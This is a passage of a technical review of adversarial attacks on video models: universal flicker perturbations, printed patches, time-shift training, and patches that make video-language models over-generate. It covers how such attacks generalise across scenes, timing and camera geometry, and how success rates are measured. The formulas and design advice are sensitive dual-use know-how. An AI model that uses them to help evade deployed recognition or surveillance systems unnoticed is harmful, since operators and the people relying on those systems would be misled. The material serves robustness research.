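# Generalisation of adversarial video attacks across scenes, lighting conditions and camera angles

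## What it means for a video attack to generalise

An adversarial video attack is a deliberate change to a video, or to the scene in front of the camera, that causes a computer model to misread what the video shows. The change may be a faint alteration of pixels, a printed pattern on an object or a lamp flickering in chosen colours. An attacker develops the change using one set of recordings, then applies it in others with different people, lighting or camera positions. The attack generalises if it still works on those new recordings against the same model. Generalising is most of the difficulty for a pattern in the physical world because, as Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Across Viewpoints and Time*, the attacker designs the pattern but has no control over how cameras later observe it.

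### How a video reaches a model

A digital video is a series of still images, or frames, and each frame is a grid of pixels with a red, a green and a blue value. A video model takes in a short stretch, a clip, as one block of numbers. Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, write it as

$$X = [x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T] \in \mathbb{R}^{T \times H \times W \times C}$$

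for T frames of H rows and W columns in C colour channels.

The block of numbers a video model receives differs from what the camera stored, because software first drops frames, shrinks the rest and often crops the edges. In *See It Before You Grab It*, a study of basketball broadcasts, Barrera-Roy and Clapés (2025) shrink frames from 1280 × 720 pixels to 455 × 255 and warn that too much shrinking can erase small cues such as the ball. They also drop frames, keeping every fourth one, so a 60-per-second recording is left with 15 per second. In one test in *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) give Meta's video model of the same name 32 frames at 8 per second, each 256 × 256 pixels, which amounts to four seconds of video and about 6.3 million numbers. *JFAA* (2026), a competition entry built on the later V-JEPA 2.1, uses the same number of frames at the same rate but enlarges each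 to 384 × 384.

How a model resizes, crops and samples video matters to an attacker. A pattern that looks large in the original recording may shrink to a few dozen pixels, lose its fine detail or fall outside the crop. Two models can also receive quite different input from the same recording. Xia and colleagues test one model that takes 10 frames and another that takes 32, and some of their models combine predictions over three crops of the same frames.

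A live camera adds a complication because its stream has no natural beginning. Li, Song and colleagues (2018) describe the usual solution, a sliding window, in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*. The model scores a short run of frames (16 in the model they attack), then the window moves along and the model scores the next run.

A video model's output depends on its task. In action recognition, the model assigns a label, such as "ironing", to the action in a clip. *Enhancing Video Understanding* (2025) explains that some actions can be recognised from a single well-chosen frame, while others require several. A pattern that spoils a few frames may therefore cause an error for some actions but not others. Action anticipation asks for the label before the action starts. In the kitchen test that Assran and colleagues use, the clip ends one second before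 the action, and the model must name both the verb and the object. Object detection means drawing a box around each object in a frame and naming it. Tracking links those boxes over time, so that one person keeps the same identity from frame to frame. Success rates from these tasks measure different things, because an error is a wrong label in recognition, a wrong forecast in anticipation, a missed or misnamed object in detection, and a lost or swapped identity in tracking.

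### Perturbations and gradients

The change an attacker makes to a clip is called the perturbation, usually written δ. Pony and colleagues write the altered clip as X + δ, where X is the original, and it is adversarial if the model gives it a different label from the one it gave X. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any different label, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong label the attacker chose beforehand, which is harder.

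Attackers rarely find δ by guessing. Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that a loss falls. The loss is a single number that grows as the output moves away from the right answer, and calculus gives its slope, or gradient, with respect to every weight. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the input. The result indicates, for every colour value of every pixel in every frame, whether a slight increase would push the loss up or down. The fast gradient sign method takes one step in the harmful direction everywhere at once:

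$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_X \, L(F(X), y)\right)$$

Here F is the model, y the correct label, L the loss and ε the largest change the attacker allows to any value. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes later refinements of this method. An iterative version takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time, and projected gradient descent does the same from a random starting point.

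In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights, which are needed to compute the gradient directly. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a common workaround in which the attacker trains a substitute model on those input-output pairs and attacks the substitute.

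A gradient is also local. It describes how the output responds near one particular clip, and a perturbation that follows it may depend on details which no other clip shares. The standard remedy is to look for a single δ that raises the average loss over many clips:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} L\left(F(X_n + \delta), y_n\right)$$

Such a search produces a universal perturbation, a single fixed change meant to work on many videos, including videos outside the N examples. Expectation over Transformation applies the same averaging to randomly sampled changes of view, scale and appearance. Both methods average only over what the attacker included, so neither guarantees an effect under conditions absent from the sample.

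### Digital and physical attacks

In a digital attack, the attacker changes pixel values after the camera has recorded them. Li and colleagues assume an intruder who intercepts the video stream on its way to the model, or malicious software already running on the system. Such an attacker can change every number in the clip. The main model that Pony and colleagues attack takes clips of 90 frames at 224 × 224 pixels, which is about 13.5 million numbers.

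A physical attacker controls only an object or a light. Wei and colleagues divide the process into four steps: computing the perturbation, manufacturing it, capturing it with a sensor and attacking the model. The attacker loses precision during manufacture and capture, because a printer cannot reproduce every colour on the screen, and the lens, sensor and compression all alter the image. A physical perturbation is usually plain to see, since one too faint for the camera to pick up has no effect.

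The flickering attack of Pony and colleagues adds one colour offset to each whole frame, so the attacker chooses three numbers per frame, or 270 for the 90-frame clip. Software can add these offsets to a recording (a digital attack), or a coloured bulb can cast roughly the same sequence into a room (a physical attack). With a printed patch (a pattern on a surface) or a texture (a pattern that covers an object), the attacker fixes the pattern once. The camera and the scene then determine where it appears in each frame, how much perspective distorts it and which part of it a passing hand hides.

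Many experiments lie in between, with researchers digitally adding the patch to an existing video so that it follows the surface it is supposed to sit on. This keeps the main limit of a physical attack, that only the pixels of the visible patch change, but skips printing the patch and filming the scene again. Xia and colleagues test both digitally added patches and printed ones filmed in new recordings.

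### The changes an attack may have to survive

Even a purely digital attack has to work when the scene or action changes. The perturbation may reach the model with identical values, but the rest of the video is different. The new objects and movements are evidence for another label, and the perturbation has to outweigh that evidence too.

Camera angle and distance change how the pattern appears in the video. A square patch looks like a narrow quadrilateral from the side, and from far away it covers so few pixels that neighbouring colours merge.

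Lighting alters colour and contrast, and the camera responds to the lighting. Automatic exposure brightens a dark scene and automatic white balance shifts its colours, so the same printed red can produce quite different pixel values in two recordings made under the same lamp. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2019), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, fixed white balance, exposure time and focus by hand for this reason. If these settings are left on automatic, an experiment on lighting also measures the effects of the camera's adjustments.

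Start time matters when the perturbation varies over time. Even an attacker who knows that the model reads 16 frames at once may be unable to predict when each window begins, as Li and colleagues stress. Colours meant for the first frame could then fall on the ninth. A printed patch avoids this problem because it doesn't change over time, although the action around it may be at an earlier or later stage.

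A moving camera differs from a new fixed angle because the view changes within a single clip. The patch can grow as the camera approaches, slide towards the edge of the frame, blur or disappear behind an arm. Xia and colleagues call the frame-by-frame record of the patch's position, shape and visibility an observation trajectory. A model that combines information across frames may respond differently to two clips that contain the same views of a patch in a different order.

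Outside the laboratory, these changes happen together. Someone who carries a camera from a kitchen into a garden changes the scene, the light, the distances and the movement within seconds. If the attack then fails, the failure does not show which change caused it.

Transfer is separate from generalisation across recording conditions, because the model changes while those conditions can stay the same. Pony and colleagues define transfer as the ability of an attack to influence a model that the attacker did not know when developing the attack. An attack can have either property without the other. A patch may fool one model from every angle but not a second model, or fool five models in one photograph but none of them once the camera moves a metre. The literature often fails to distinguish the two. Wei and colleagues, for instance, use "robustness" for survival across scenes, across models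 and under physical constraints. A claim that an attack is robust therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the the scene, the model or something else changed.

### Success rate, gain and controls

The usual measure is the attack success rate:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{eligible cases in which the attack causes the intended error}}{\text{all eligible cases}}$$

Models also make mistakes when nobody attacks them. Attack gain takes those mistakes into account:

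$$\text{attack gain} = \text{error rate with the attack} - \text{error rate without it, under the same conditions}$$

In an invented example, a researcher films 100 pairs of clips of people at work, with a patch on the table in one clip of each pair. The model mislabels 60 of the clips with the patch and 25 of those without it, a gain of 35 percentage points. Crediting the patch with all 60 errors would overstate its effect, because the model makes 25 errors without it.

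The pattern may not account for all 35 points either, because any patch covers part of the scene and adds an odd object to it. Suppose a plain white square of the same size, in the same place, leads to 40 errors. Then 15 of the 35 points come from having a square there, and 20 from the pattern. A control patch separates these two effects. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero used a square of white office paper, while Xia and colleagues used black and random textures in their computer-drawn tests and white ones in their filmed tests. For a flickering light, the equivalent control is another flicker. Pony and colleagues compared theirs with random colours from the same range and with a shuffled copy of their own sequence. The shuffled copy contains the same values, so any advantage of the original must come from their order.

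The reported figure can depend as much on which clips are counted as on the patch. Many studies count only clips that the model labelled correctly before the attack, of which there are 75 in the example. The two error totals are not enough to work out how many of these the model then got wrong, because a patch can also correct a mistake, perhaps by hiding a misleading object. If the patch corrected 5 of the original 25 errors, 20 old errors remain, and 40 of the 60 errors after the attack are new.

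| What the researcher computes from the same 100 clips | Result |
|---|---|
| All errors with the patch, divided by all clips | 60% |
| Clips that turned from right to wrong, divided by the 75 initially right | 53% |
| Clips that turned from right to wrong, divided by all clips | 40% |
| Attack gain over no patch | 35 points |
| Attack gain over a white patch | 20 points |

The 53% would be 47% if the patch had corrected none of the old errors, and 80% if it had corrected all 25. The gain over no patch is 35 points in every case.

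Published studies use all of these ways of counting. Xia and colleagues divide by the initially correct cases, as does *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar images. The formula in *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), on traffic signs, counts the same changes from right to wrong but divides by all images. *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (2023) includes the control in the count, so an image qualifies as a success only if the model still classifies it correctly with the original, harmless version of the patch. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) defines success as moving the prediction to the intended class, and reports accuracy with and without the patch alongside that rate. The definition of the related term "fooling ratio" also varies. Zhang and colleagues use it for the share of predictions that change at all, which would include a change from one wrong label to another. Pony and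 colleagues first remove the videos that the model misclassified without the attack.

The baseline matters even more for generalisation, because it changes with the conditions. Suppose the researcher dims the lamp, and the errors rise from 60 to 75 with the patch and from 25 to 70 without it. The patch looks more effective by raw error count, but its gain has fallen from 35 points to 5. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero based their score on this comparison. For each combination of distance, lighting and patch position, they subtract the detection rate with the patch from the rate without it, then average over the combinations. A negative score means that the patch helped the model find the object. They note that the score does not distinguish a weak attack from a weak baseline. In the dim room, the model got only 30 clips right without the patch, so even a perfect attack could have gained no more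 than 30 points. Reports of experiments should therefore give both error rates as well as their difference.

### Held-out videos and changed conditions

Researchers normally test a universal perturbation on held-out videos, which are clips from the same dataset that were not used to make it. Xia and colleagues, for example, optimise a texture on 356 kitchen clips and test it on 249 others. This can reveal a perturbation that works only because of peculiarities in the clips used to make it, which a test on those same clips would miss.

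But clips from one dataset have much in common. Theirs come from EPIC-KITCHENS-100, which Assran and colleagues describe as 100 hours of cooking filmed from the cook's viewpoint in 45 kitchens. A held-out clip shows a new moment and perhaps a new room, but not a street, a night scene or the view from a ceiling camera. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how well V-JEPA 2 performs outside kitchens, so even its baseline error rate there is uncertain.

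To test whether an attack generalises, a researcher has to change a specific condition, such as the lamp or the camera height, and keep the others constant. When two conditions vary, the cleanest design tests every combination of them. Xia and colleagues combine familiar and new video content with familiar and new observation trajectories, producing four groups of clips that let them examine each factor separately. They also fix the texture before the test. Computing a new pattern for every lamp and angle shows that the model is vulnerable under each condition, which is a weaker finding than showing that one pattern works under all of them. The set of viewing conditions in which a pattern succeeds is called its operational envelope, and only a fixed pattern has one.

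## One perturbation for many different videos

Video content is the easiest condition to vary, because software can add exactly the same perturbation to thousands of clips of different people, places and actions. Most research on universal perturbations for video tests them this way. A single perturbation can cause errors on thousands of clips that weren't used to create it, but it usually has to be much stronger than one made for a single clip.

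### Searching for a shared pattern

Pony and colleagues use the same objective for one clip and for many:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \ell\left(F(X_n+\delta),\, t_n\right) + \lambda\left[\beta_1 D_1(\delta) + \beta_2 D_2(\delta)\right]$$

Here $t_n$ is the correct label of clip n. Unlike an ordinary training loss, ℓ shrinks as the model moves towards an error, so the attacker minimises it. The D terms penalise visibility. One grows with the size of the colour offsets and the other with how abruptly they change between frames, while λ and β weight the two penalties. The same δ appears in every term of the sum, so the search produces a universal perturbation when N is in the thousands and a perturbation for one clip when N is 1.

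The loss for each clip depends on the gap between two probabilities:

$$\ell_m = y_t - \max_{i \neq t} y_i + m, \qquad \ell = \max\left(0,\ \min\left(\tfrac{1}{m}\ell_m^2,\ \ell_m\right)\right)$$

The first probability, $y_t$, belongs to the correct label, and the second to the most probable wrong one. Once the wrong label leads by the margin m, the loss is zero and the clip stops influencing the search. With a single clip, only the visibility penalties then remain, so the optimiser makes the flicker fainter. In one run that Pony and colleagues describe, the label flipped at step 40 and the flicker was still getting fainter at step 600. With thousands of clips, some are always still correctly labelled, and their losses keep the flicker strong.

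Pony and colleagues computed their universal flicker on the validation clips of Kinetics-400, a collection of videos of 400 human actions, and tested it on 5,000 clips from the separate test set.

### Why unrelated scenes can share a weakness

It isn't obvious that such a δ should exist. A classifier divides the space of possible clips into regions, one for each label, and an attack has to push a clip across a boundary. The gradient gives roughly the quickest direction across. In a space with millions of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a push that changes the label of a juggling clip should have almost no effect on a swimming clip.

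The usual explanation is that these directions are related. *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (2021) links universal perturbations to geometric correlations between different parts of a classifier's decision boundary, an idea from work on images by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017). These correlations may arise partly because a convolutional network applies the same small filters to every input. A pattern that strongly activates those filters disturbs the network's internal features whether the clip shows a kitchen or a football pitch.

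Universal perturbations for images also have recognisable patterns of repeated stripes and blobs. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) calls these structures "not fully understood", but proposes that similar textures could fool a network even if the attacker has never seen its internals. The textures come from procedural noise, formulas that computer graphics artists use to draw clouds or marble. If such a texture works, at least part of the weakness comes from the type of network and not from any particular scene.

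The same geometry explains why a shared pattern has to be stronger. Suppose the correct label of clip n leads by $r_n$, and that a small change δ reduces the lead in proportion to the gradient $g_n$. The label then changes when

$$\|\delta\| \;\geq\; \frac{r_n}{\|g_n\| \cos\theta_n}$$

where $\theta_n$ is the angle between δ and the best direction for that clip. A perturbation made for one clip can point straight along the best direction, so the cosine is 1. A shared perturbation points somewhere in between the best directions for many clips. At 60 degrees off, it has to be twice as long, and at 80 degrees nearly six times. It must also be long enough for the stubborn clips, whereas a tailor-made perturbation only has to deal with its own. Beyond 90 degrees the gradients conflict, and in this simple picture no amount of strength helps. Real networks are curved, so the formula is only a guide.

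### The price in strength

Pony and colleagues measured the extra strength this requires on I3D, an action-recognition model from 2017. They measure strength as the average size of the colour offset, as a percentage of the full pixel range.

| What the flicker had to work on | Clips fooled | Mean strength | Same strength on a 0–255 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known clip | 100% | 1.0% | about 3 levels |
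| Any clip of one action | 90.2% | 13.0% | about 33 levels |
| Any clip of any action | 93.0% | 15.5% | about 40 levels |
| Any clip of any action, from any starting frame | 83.1% | 18.0% | about 46 levels |

The researchers tested each flicker behind the 100% figure on the same clip they had computed it for, so that figure is not evidence of generalisation. The other rows come from held-out clips.

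Moving from one clip to other clips of the same action multiplied the strength by 13, while moving from one action to all 400 added only 2.5 percentage points. Videos of people ironing evidently differ enough in the room, the clothes and the framing that a flicker that works across them needs most of the strength of a fully universal one. Some actions were also much easier to attack than others. The 90.2% is an average over 100 actions, each with its own flicker, with a standard deviation of nearly 12 points.

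Almost any flicker as strong as 40 levels would cause some errors. Pony and colleagues therefore capped the offset at several values and compared the optimised sequence with the random controls. The table gives their results for I3D.

| Largest allowed offset | Optimised flicker | Shuffled copy | Random mix of its two extreme values | Lead over the better control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26.2% | 11.9% | 12.2% | 14.0 points |
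| 10% | 58.4% | 22.9% | 23.6% | 34.8 points |
| 15% | 78.1% | 29.3% | 34.2% | 43.9 points |
| 20% | 93.0% | 42.0% | 48.0% | 45.0 points |

A random flicker of the same range therefore achieves about half of the 93%. Optimising the sequence adds the remaining 45 points, which is a lot for 270 numbers that contain no picture. Raising the cap from 15% to 20% added 14.9 points to the optimised attack and 13.8 to the random one, so the optimised attack's lead barely grew, and nearly all of the late improvement came from making the flicker stronger. On three other models from the same period, R(2+1)D, R3D and MC3, the lead at the 20% cap was between 30 and 37 points.

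How strong the perturbation must be also depends on how many values the attacker can set. A uniform colour offset restricts the attacker severely, so it must be stronger than a perturbation that changes each pixel separately.

### When the clip starts at the wrong frame

A flicker's start time matters because video models such as I3D combine neighbouring frames, so the effect of an offset depends on the frames before and after it. In 2019, Li, Neupane and colleagues measured how much start time matters for C3D, an early video model that takes 16 frames at a time, in *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*.

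When ordinary perturbations were computed for overlapping clips, the perturbation for a given frame changed with the frame's position in the clip. If a frame was fifth in one clip and ninth in another, its two perturbations had a correlation of only 0.39. In a live stream, the model usually receives the attacker's 16-frame pattern in two pieces, the end of one repetition followed by the start of the next.

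Training on clips with many different starting points does not solve this. In that kind of training the video shifts, but the first frame of the perturbation still always meets the first frame the model receives. The attacker has to shift the perturbation relative to the model's window. Both Li and colleagues and Pony and colleagues do so with a cyclic shift, called Roll, which moves frames from one end of the pattern to the other:

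$$\text{Roll}(\delta, \tau) = (\delta_{\tau+1}, \dots, \delta_T, \delta_1, \dots, \delta_\tau)$$

If the attacker plays a pattern of T frames in a loop, any window of T frames contains one of these shifted versions, so the attacker needs a δ that works for every τ. Pony and colleagues pick a random τ for each video at each step of the search, and again during the test. The resulting perturbation fooled 83.1% of clips, 9.9 points fewer than the synchronised flicker, even though it was stronger. This is an average over random shifts, so the attack may be considerably less effective from some starting frames than from others.

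Li and colleagues build the shift into a different kind of search. They train a second neural network, a generator, to turn random noise into a 16-frame perturbation. C3D stays fixed and supplies the gradients that improve the generator. Once training ends, the attacker keeps one output and adds it to the whole stream. The aim is also narrower than general disruption. The perturbation should cause errors on one chosen action and leave the rest alone, so that an operator doesn't notice a system that has suddenly stopped working:

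$$\min_G \sum_{o} \Big\{ \lambda \sum_{x \in \text{chosen}} -\log\left[1-Q_{c(x)}(x + \text{Roll}(G(z),o))\right] + \sum_{x \in \text{others}} -\log Q_{c(x)}(x + \text{Roll}(G(z),o)) \Big\}$$

G(z) is the generator's output and $Q_{c(x)}$ is the model's score for the correct label. The first inner sum falls when the model misses the chosen action, and the second falls when it recognises everything else. The outer sum runs over all the shifts.

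On UCF-101, a set of YouTube clips showing 101 actions, the chosen action was applying lipstick. Without the shifts, the perturbation caused errors on 84.5% of held-out lipstick clips when it started on the right frame, but on an average of 68.3% across all starting frames. With the shifts, the average was 84%. The model misclassified 4.5% of these clips without an attack, so the shifted perturbation raised the error rate by almost 80 percentage points. In one lipstick clip, the unshifted version worked from four of the 16 starting positions, all within two frames of the correct one, and the shifted version worked from all 16.

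Timing mattered more on Jester, a collection of hand gesture videos. A hand sliding right can look the same in a single frame as one sliding left, so the model has to use the order of frames to tell them apart. The average error rate for a rightward slide was 12.9% with no attack, 52.4% with the attack but no shifts, and 85.1% with the shifts added.

Each of these figures applies to a single action, and UCF-101 averages about 37 test videos per action, so the lipstick result comes from a few dozen videos. The attempt to spare other actions worked unevenly. For lipstick, the perturbation made without the second sum caused errors on 54.8% of clips of other actions. Adding that sum cut the error rate to about 12%, not far above the model's normal 8.2%.

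Attackers can avoid the timing problem by using the same image in every frame. Li and colleagues also tested this. On lipstick clips, it did as well as the moving pattern, causing errors on 87.6% of them. For the hand-shaking gesture, it caused errors on 70.9% of clips, against 79.0% for the moving pattern, and the model recognised only 54.8% of the other gestures correctly. A still pattern seems to be enough when the action can be recognised from appearance, but less so when the model relies on movement.

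### Patterns made from noise and photographs

The attacks by Pony and colleagues and Li and colleagues require the target model's gradients, but two later methods do not. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal 3-Dimensional Perturbations for Black-Box Attacks on Video Recognition Systems*, argued that earlier attacks simply added two-dimensional patterns to the frames and so risked disturbing the video more than necessary. The third dimension in their title is time. According to Kim, Son and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Temporal Consistency*, the 2021 method optimises a noise generator to create the universal perturbation. Such a generator can make the search much smaller. For images, according to *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples*, an attacker can adjust a few settings of a noise formula instead of searching over 100,000 or more pixel values.

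Kim and colleagues go further and use no video at all. They start with 10,000 photographs and an image-recognition network, and compute a perturbation of 32 frames. For each photograph x and each frame n of the perturbation, they minimise two kinds of similarity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k} \text{Sim}\left(F(x+\eta_k),\, F(x+\delta^n)\right) + \sum_{j} \text{Sim}\left(F(x+\delta^n),\, F(x+\delta^{n+j})\right)$$

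F now stands for features inside the image network, $\eta_k$ is random noise that discourages overfitting, and j runs over the two frames on either side. The first sum makes the altered photograph unlike the original. The second treats the photograph as a frozen video and makes neighbouring frames unlike each other. Consecutive frames of real video are nearly identical, and Kim and colleagues exploit the models' dependence on this similarity. The largest change to any pixel value was 16 levels out of 255, or 6.3%.

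When the pattern was repeated to fill 64-frame clips from Kinetics-400, six video models misclassified an average of 79.3% of them. On UCF-101 the average was 52.0%. Without an attack, the models' average error was about 29% on Kinetics and about 10% on UCF-101. Kim and colleagues do not state whether they left out clips that the models already got wrong. If they counted every clip, the attack raised the error rate by roughly 51 points on Kinetics and 42 on UCF-101, so most of the gap between the datasets comes from the models' higher error on Kinetics before the attack.

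These averages also don't isolate the effect of new videos, because the attacker had access to neither the videos nor the video models. Failures could come from poor generalisation or from poor transfer between models. Kim and colleagues provide a cleaner result with the conventional universal perturbations they computed for comparison, which they made on one group of UCF-101 clips and tested on another. When they used the same model for both steps, error rates reached 98.9%, 94.5% and 98.0% on three models. These perturbations, which could change each pixel separately within the 6.3% limit, generalised better than the much stronger flicker, although the models and datasets differ.

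In one comparison, more averaging did not always help. A method that also averages over time-shifted copies of the training clips did almost as well on two of the models, at about 97%. On the third, TPN-101, the attack had practically no effect, even though it was made for that model. It led to errors on 6.9% of the unseen clips, compared with a normal error rate of 6.4%.

### Video-language models

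All the models so far choose from a fixed list of labels. A video-language model instead composes an answer to a written question about a clip, so an attacker can target the answer's content or its length. In *VIDDoS*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) target length. They paste one fixed patch into the same corner of every frame, optimised so that the model keeps writing when it should answer yes or no, which wastes computing time. They measure output in tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces, up to a limit of 512. A long answer can still be correct, so their figures are not comparable with the error rates of classifiers.

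The most useful experiment on generalisation comes from Tang and colleagues, who optimise a patch on each of three datasets and test it on all three, using the model LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B. BDDX and D²-City contain driving footage, while VideoSimpleQA contains general videos with factual questions. With a patch made on BDDX, the model generated an average of 486.6 tokens on D²-City, compared with 3 normally. On VideoSimpleQA, the same patch gave an average of 63 tokens, compared with 89.4 normally, so there is no sign that it lengthened the answers.

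Tang and colleagues attribute the failure to the patch overfitting to features such as dashboards and road surfaces. They may be right, but the questions changed along with the scenes. In the driving tests, the model makes short decisions, such as whether the driver must take over, while in VideoSimpleQA it checks a factual statement. Separating the two possible causes would require asking the driving questions about the general videos, or the factual questions about the driving videos.

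Results within a single dataset are harder to interpret. Tang and colleagues describe no split between the videos used to make a patch and those used to test it. The averages they report for Qwen3-VL-4B on BDDX also vary a good deal, from 172.6 tokens in one experiment to 394.6 in another and 487.3 in a third. The difference between 487 and 63 tokens in the grid is large enough to take seriously, but smaller differences between cells might mean little.

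The attack also depends on the perturbation's strength. When Tang and colleagues replaced the solid patch with a faint perturbation, Qwen3-VL produced 2 tokens, the same as with no attack. The patch leaves most of the frame untouched but replaces everything beneath it. Patch size mattered too, as the model produced 94.5 tokens with a square patch 48 pixels a side and 307.8 with one 224 pixels a side.

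*CAVALRY-V* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) aims to cause wrong answers, using a generator that takes in each video and computes a new perturbation for it. Only the generator stays the same across videos, so success on new videos shows that it has learned a general procedure, not that any single pattern works on them all. Li and colleagues also train a generator, but theirs starts from random noise and never receives the video, so its output can be fixed in advance. Despite the word "universal" in its title, *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack* (2019), which adds a few altered frames such as a black screen with "thanks for watching", describes perturbations computed on each video.

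CAVALRY-V compares its perturbations, which are tailored to each video, with a fixed pattern. For the fixed pattern, Zhang, Hu and colleagues added X-Transfer, a universal perturbation that other researchers had published for image-and-text models, to every frame. They tested both attacks on MMBench-Video, a benchmark that scores answers to questions about videos, with seven models including GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two commercial models since superseded. The average score fell from 1.63 to 1.51 with the fixed pattern and to 1.47 with the tailored perturbations, so the fixed pattern's drop was about three-quarters as large.

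The damage is modest in both cases. The "22.8% average improvement" that Zhang, Hu and colleagues report is relative to the drop in scores caused by the best rival attack. The tailored attack lowered the models' original scores by about a tenth. The benchmark comparison did not test random noise of the same strength, so it is unclear how much of that drop depends on the attack's patterns.

### New content, same pixels

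The studies differ in how closely the test videos resembled the material used to make the attack, and in whether the attack was also tested on a different model.

| Attack | Material used to make it | Test videos | New model as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal flicker, Pony and colleagues | Kinetics-400 validation clips | Kinetics-400 test clips | No |
| One-action perturbation, Li and colleagues | Training clips from UCF-101 or Jester | Held-out clips from the same dataset | No |
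| Conventional comparison, Kim and colleagues | One group of UCF-101 clips | Another group of UCF-101 clips | No, where the models match |
| Image-based perturbation, Kim and colleagues | ImageNet photographs | UCF-101 and Kinetics-400 | Yes |
| Corner patch, Tang and colleagues | BDDX driving clips | D²-City or VideoSimpleQA | No |
| Per-video generator, Zhang, Hu and colleagues | Photographs, captions, questions and Video-MME clips | MMBench-Video | Yes |

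For a known model, there is strong evidence that one digital pattern can keep working when the scene changes within a dataset. This evidence comes from several models, and the flicker was tested on thousands of held-out clips with proper controls. There is much less evidence on transfer between datasets when the model stays the same. It comes mainly from the grid by Tang and colleagues, in which a patch made for one set of driving videos also worked on another but failed on general footage.

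It would be easy to read more into the within-dataset results, because the test clips themselves are so varied. Li and colleagues point out that UCF-101 contains different camera movements, backgrounds and lighting. But that variety affects only the video underneath. If $C_v$ stands for everything the camera does to a scene s under conditions v, such as a certain angle, lamp and exposure, then a digital test and a physical attack with a pattern p give the model different inputs:

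$$\text{digital: } F\left(C_v(s) + \delta\right) \qquad\qquad \text{physical: } F\left(C_v(s \text{ with } p)\right)$$

In the digital case, δ stays outside the brackets. Dimming a kitchen lamp doesn't weaken the perturbation, and filming the cook from a corner of the ceiling doesn't shrink or tilt it. In the physical case, the camera records the pattern along with the scene, and darkens, shrinks, tilts and blurs it. A success rate of 93% on clips from thousands of different cameras therefore can't be used to estimate how well the attack works when even one camera has to record the pattern, which is why Pony and colleagues then tested their flicker with a real lamp.

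The corner patch has the same limitation because software pastes it at a fixed size, brightness and position. Tang and colleagues varied the position in one experiment, and Qwen3-VL's average output fell from 172.6 tokens to 104.2. The patch was still upright, flat and fully visible in every frame.

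## Changes of camera angle and distance

Experiments since 2017 have shown that an attacker can prepare one fixed pattern that works across a range of camera distances and angles, but the range is often narrow and success within it is uneven. Most of these experiments use classifiers or detectors that process one frame at a time, so they treat a video as a series of separate views.

### How projection changes a pattern

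In the simplest model of a camera, light from each point in the scene passes through one tiny hole on its way to the sensor. An object of width s that faces the camera at distance Z appears fs/Z pixels wide, where f is the focal length expressed in pixels. If the object is flat and turns away by an angle θ, its image also narrows by a factor of about cos θ, an effect known as foreshortening. A square patch therefore covers roughly this many pixels:

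$$A \approx \left(\frac{f s}{Z}\right)^2 \cos\theta$$

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 20 cm square patch covers about 100 by 100 pixels when seen head-on at 2 m. At 10 m and 60 degrees it covers about 10 by 20 pixels, one fiftieth of the area. Distance accounts for a factor of 25 and the angle for a factor of two. If software then shrinks the frame as much as Barrera-Roy and Clapés shrank their basketball broadcasts, about 4 by 7 pixels remain.

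The cosine is an approximation, because one side of a turned patch is closer to the camera than the other. At 2 m and 60 degrees, the near edge of the example patch is about 104 pixels tall and the far edge about 96. A homography gives the exact shape:

$$\lambda \begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = H \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here (a, b) is a point on the patch, (u, v) is its position in the image, H is a 3 × 3 matrix and λ is a scale factor that varies from point to point. The overall scale of H makes no difference, so eight numbers describe any view of a flat surface. The positions of the patch's four corners are enough to find these numbers, so software can add a flat patch to an existing video fairly convincingly once it has tracked four points.

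A small image also holds less detail. If the example patch consists of 1 cm squares, each square covers 5 by 5 pixels in the close view but only half a pixel by one pixel in the distant view. Each pixel then records a mixture of two neighbouring colours, so a fine black-and-white pattern turns grey. The same mixing occurs when software resizes a frame. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) argues that this mixing weakens an attack by smoothing away fine patterns.

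Patterns with larger details can fail for a different reason. A filter in a convolutional network covers a fixed number of pixels, so a stripe that is as wide as the filter at 2 m is only a fifth as wide in the image at 10 m and activates different filters.

Blur also mixes colours. If the camera in the example turns at 30 degrees per second with an exposure of one fiftieth of a second, each point smears over about 10 pixels, the full width of the distant patch. Occlusion hides part of the pattern, and the rest may have little effect on its own.

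Distance also makes the model's normal task harder. A patch on someone's chest covers the same share of their body at any distance, but from farther away the detector has less evidence that a person is there. The attack's success rate therefore may not fall steadily as the camera moves away.

### The dispute of 2017

Researchers had already shown that a printed adversarial image could fool a classifier through a smartphone camera. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected that such experiments ignored how a camera on a moving vehicle films an object from constantly changing distances and angles. According to Bagley and colleagues, the attacks tested in the 2017 paper generalised poorly once printing, light, distance and angle had altered the pattern.

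Athalye and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered by changing how the attacker computes the pattern. Their method, Expectation over Transformation, looks for a pattern p that works on average over many views:

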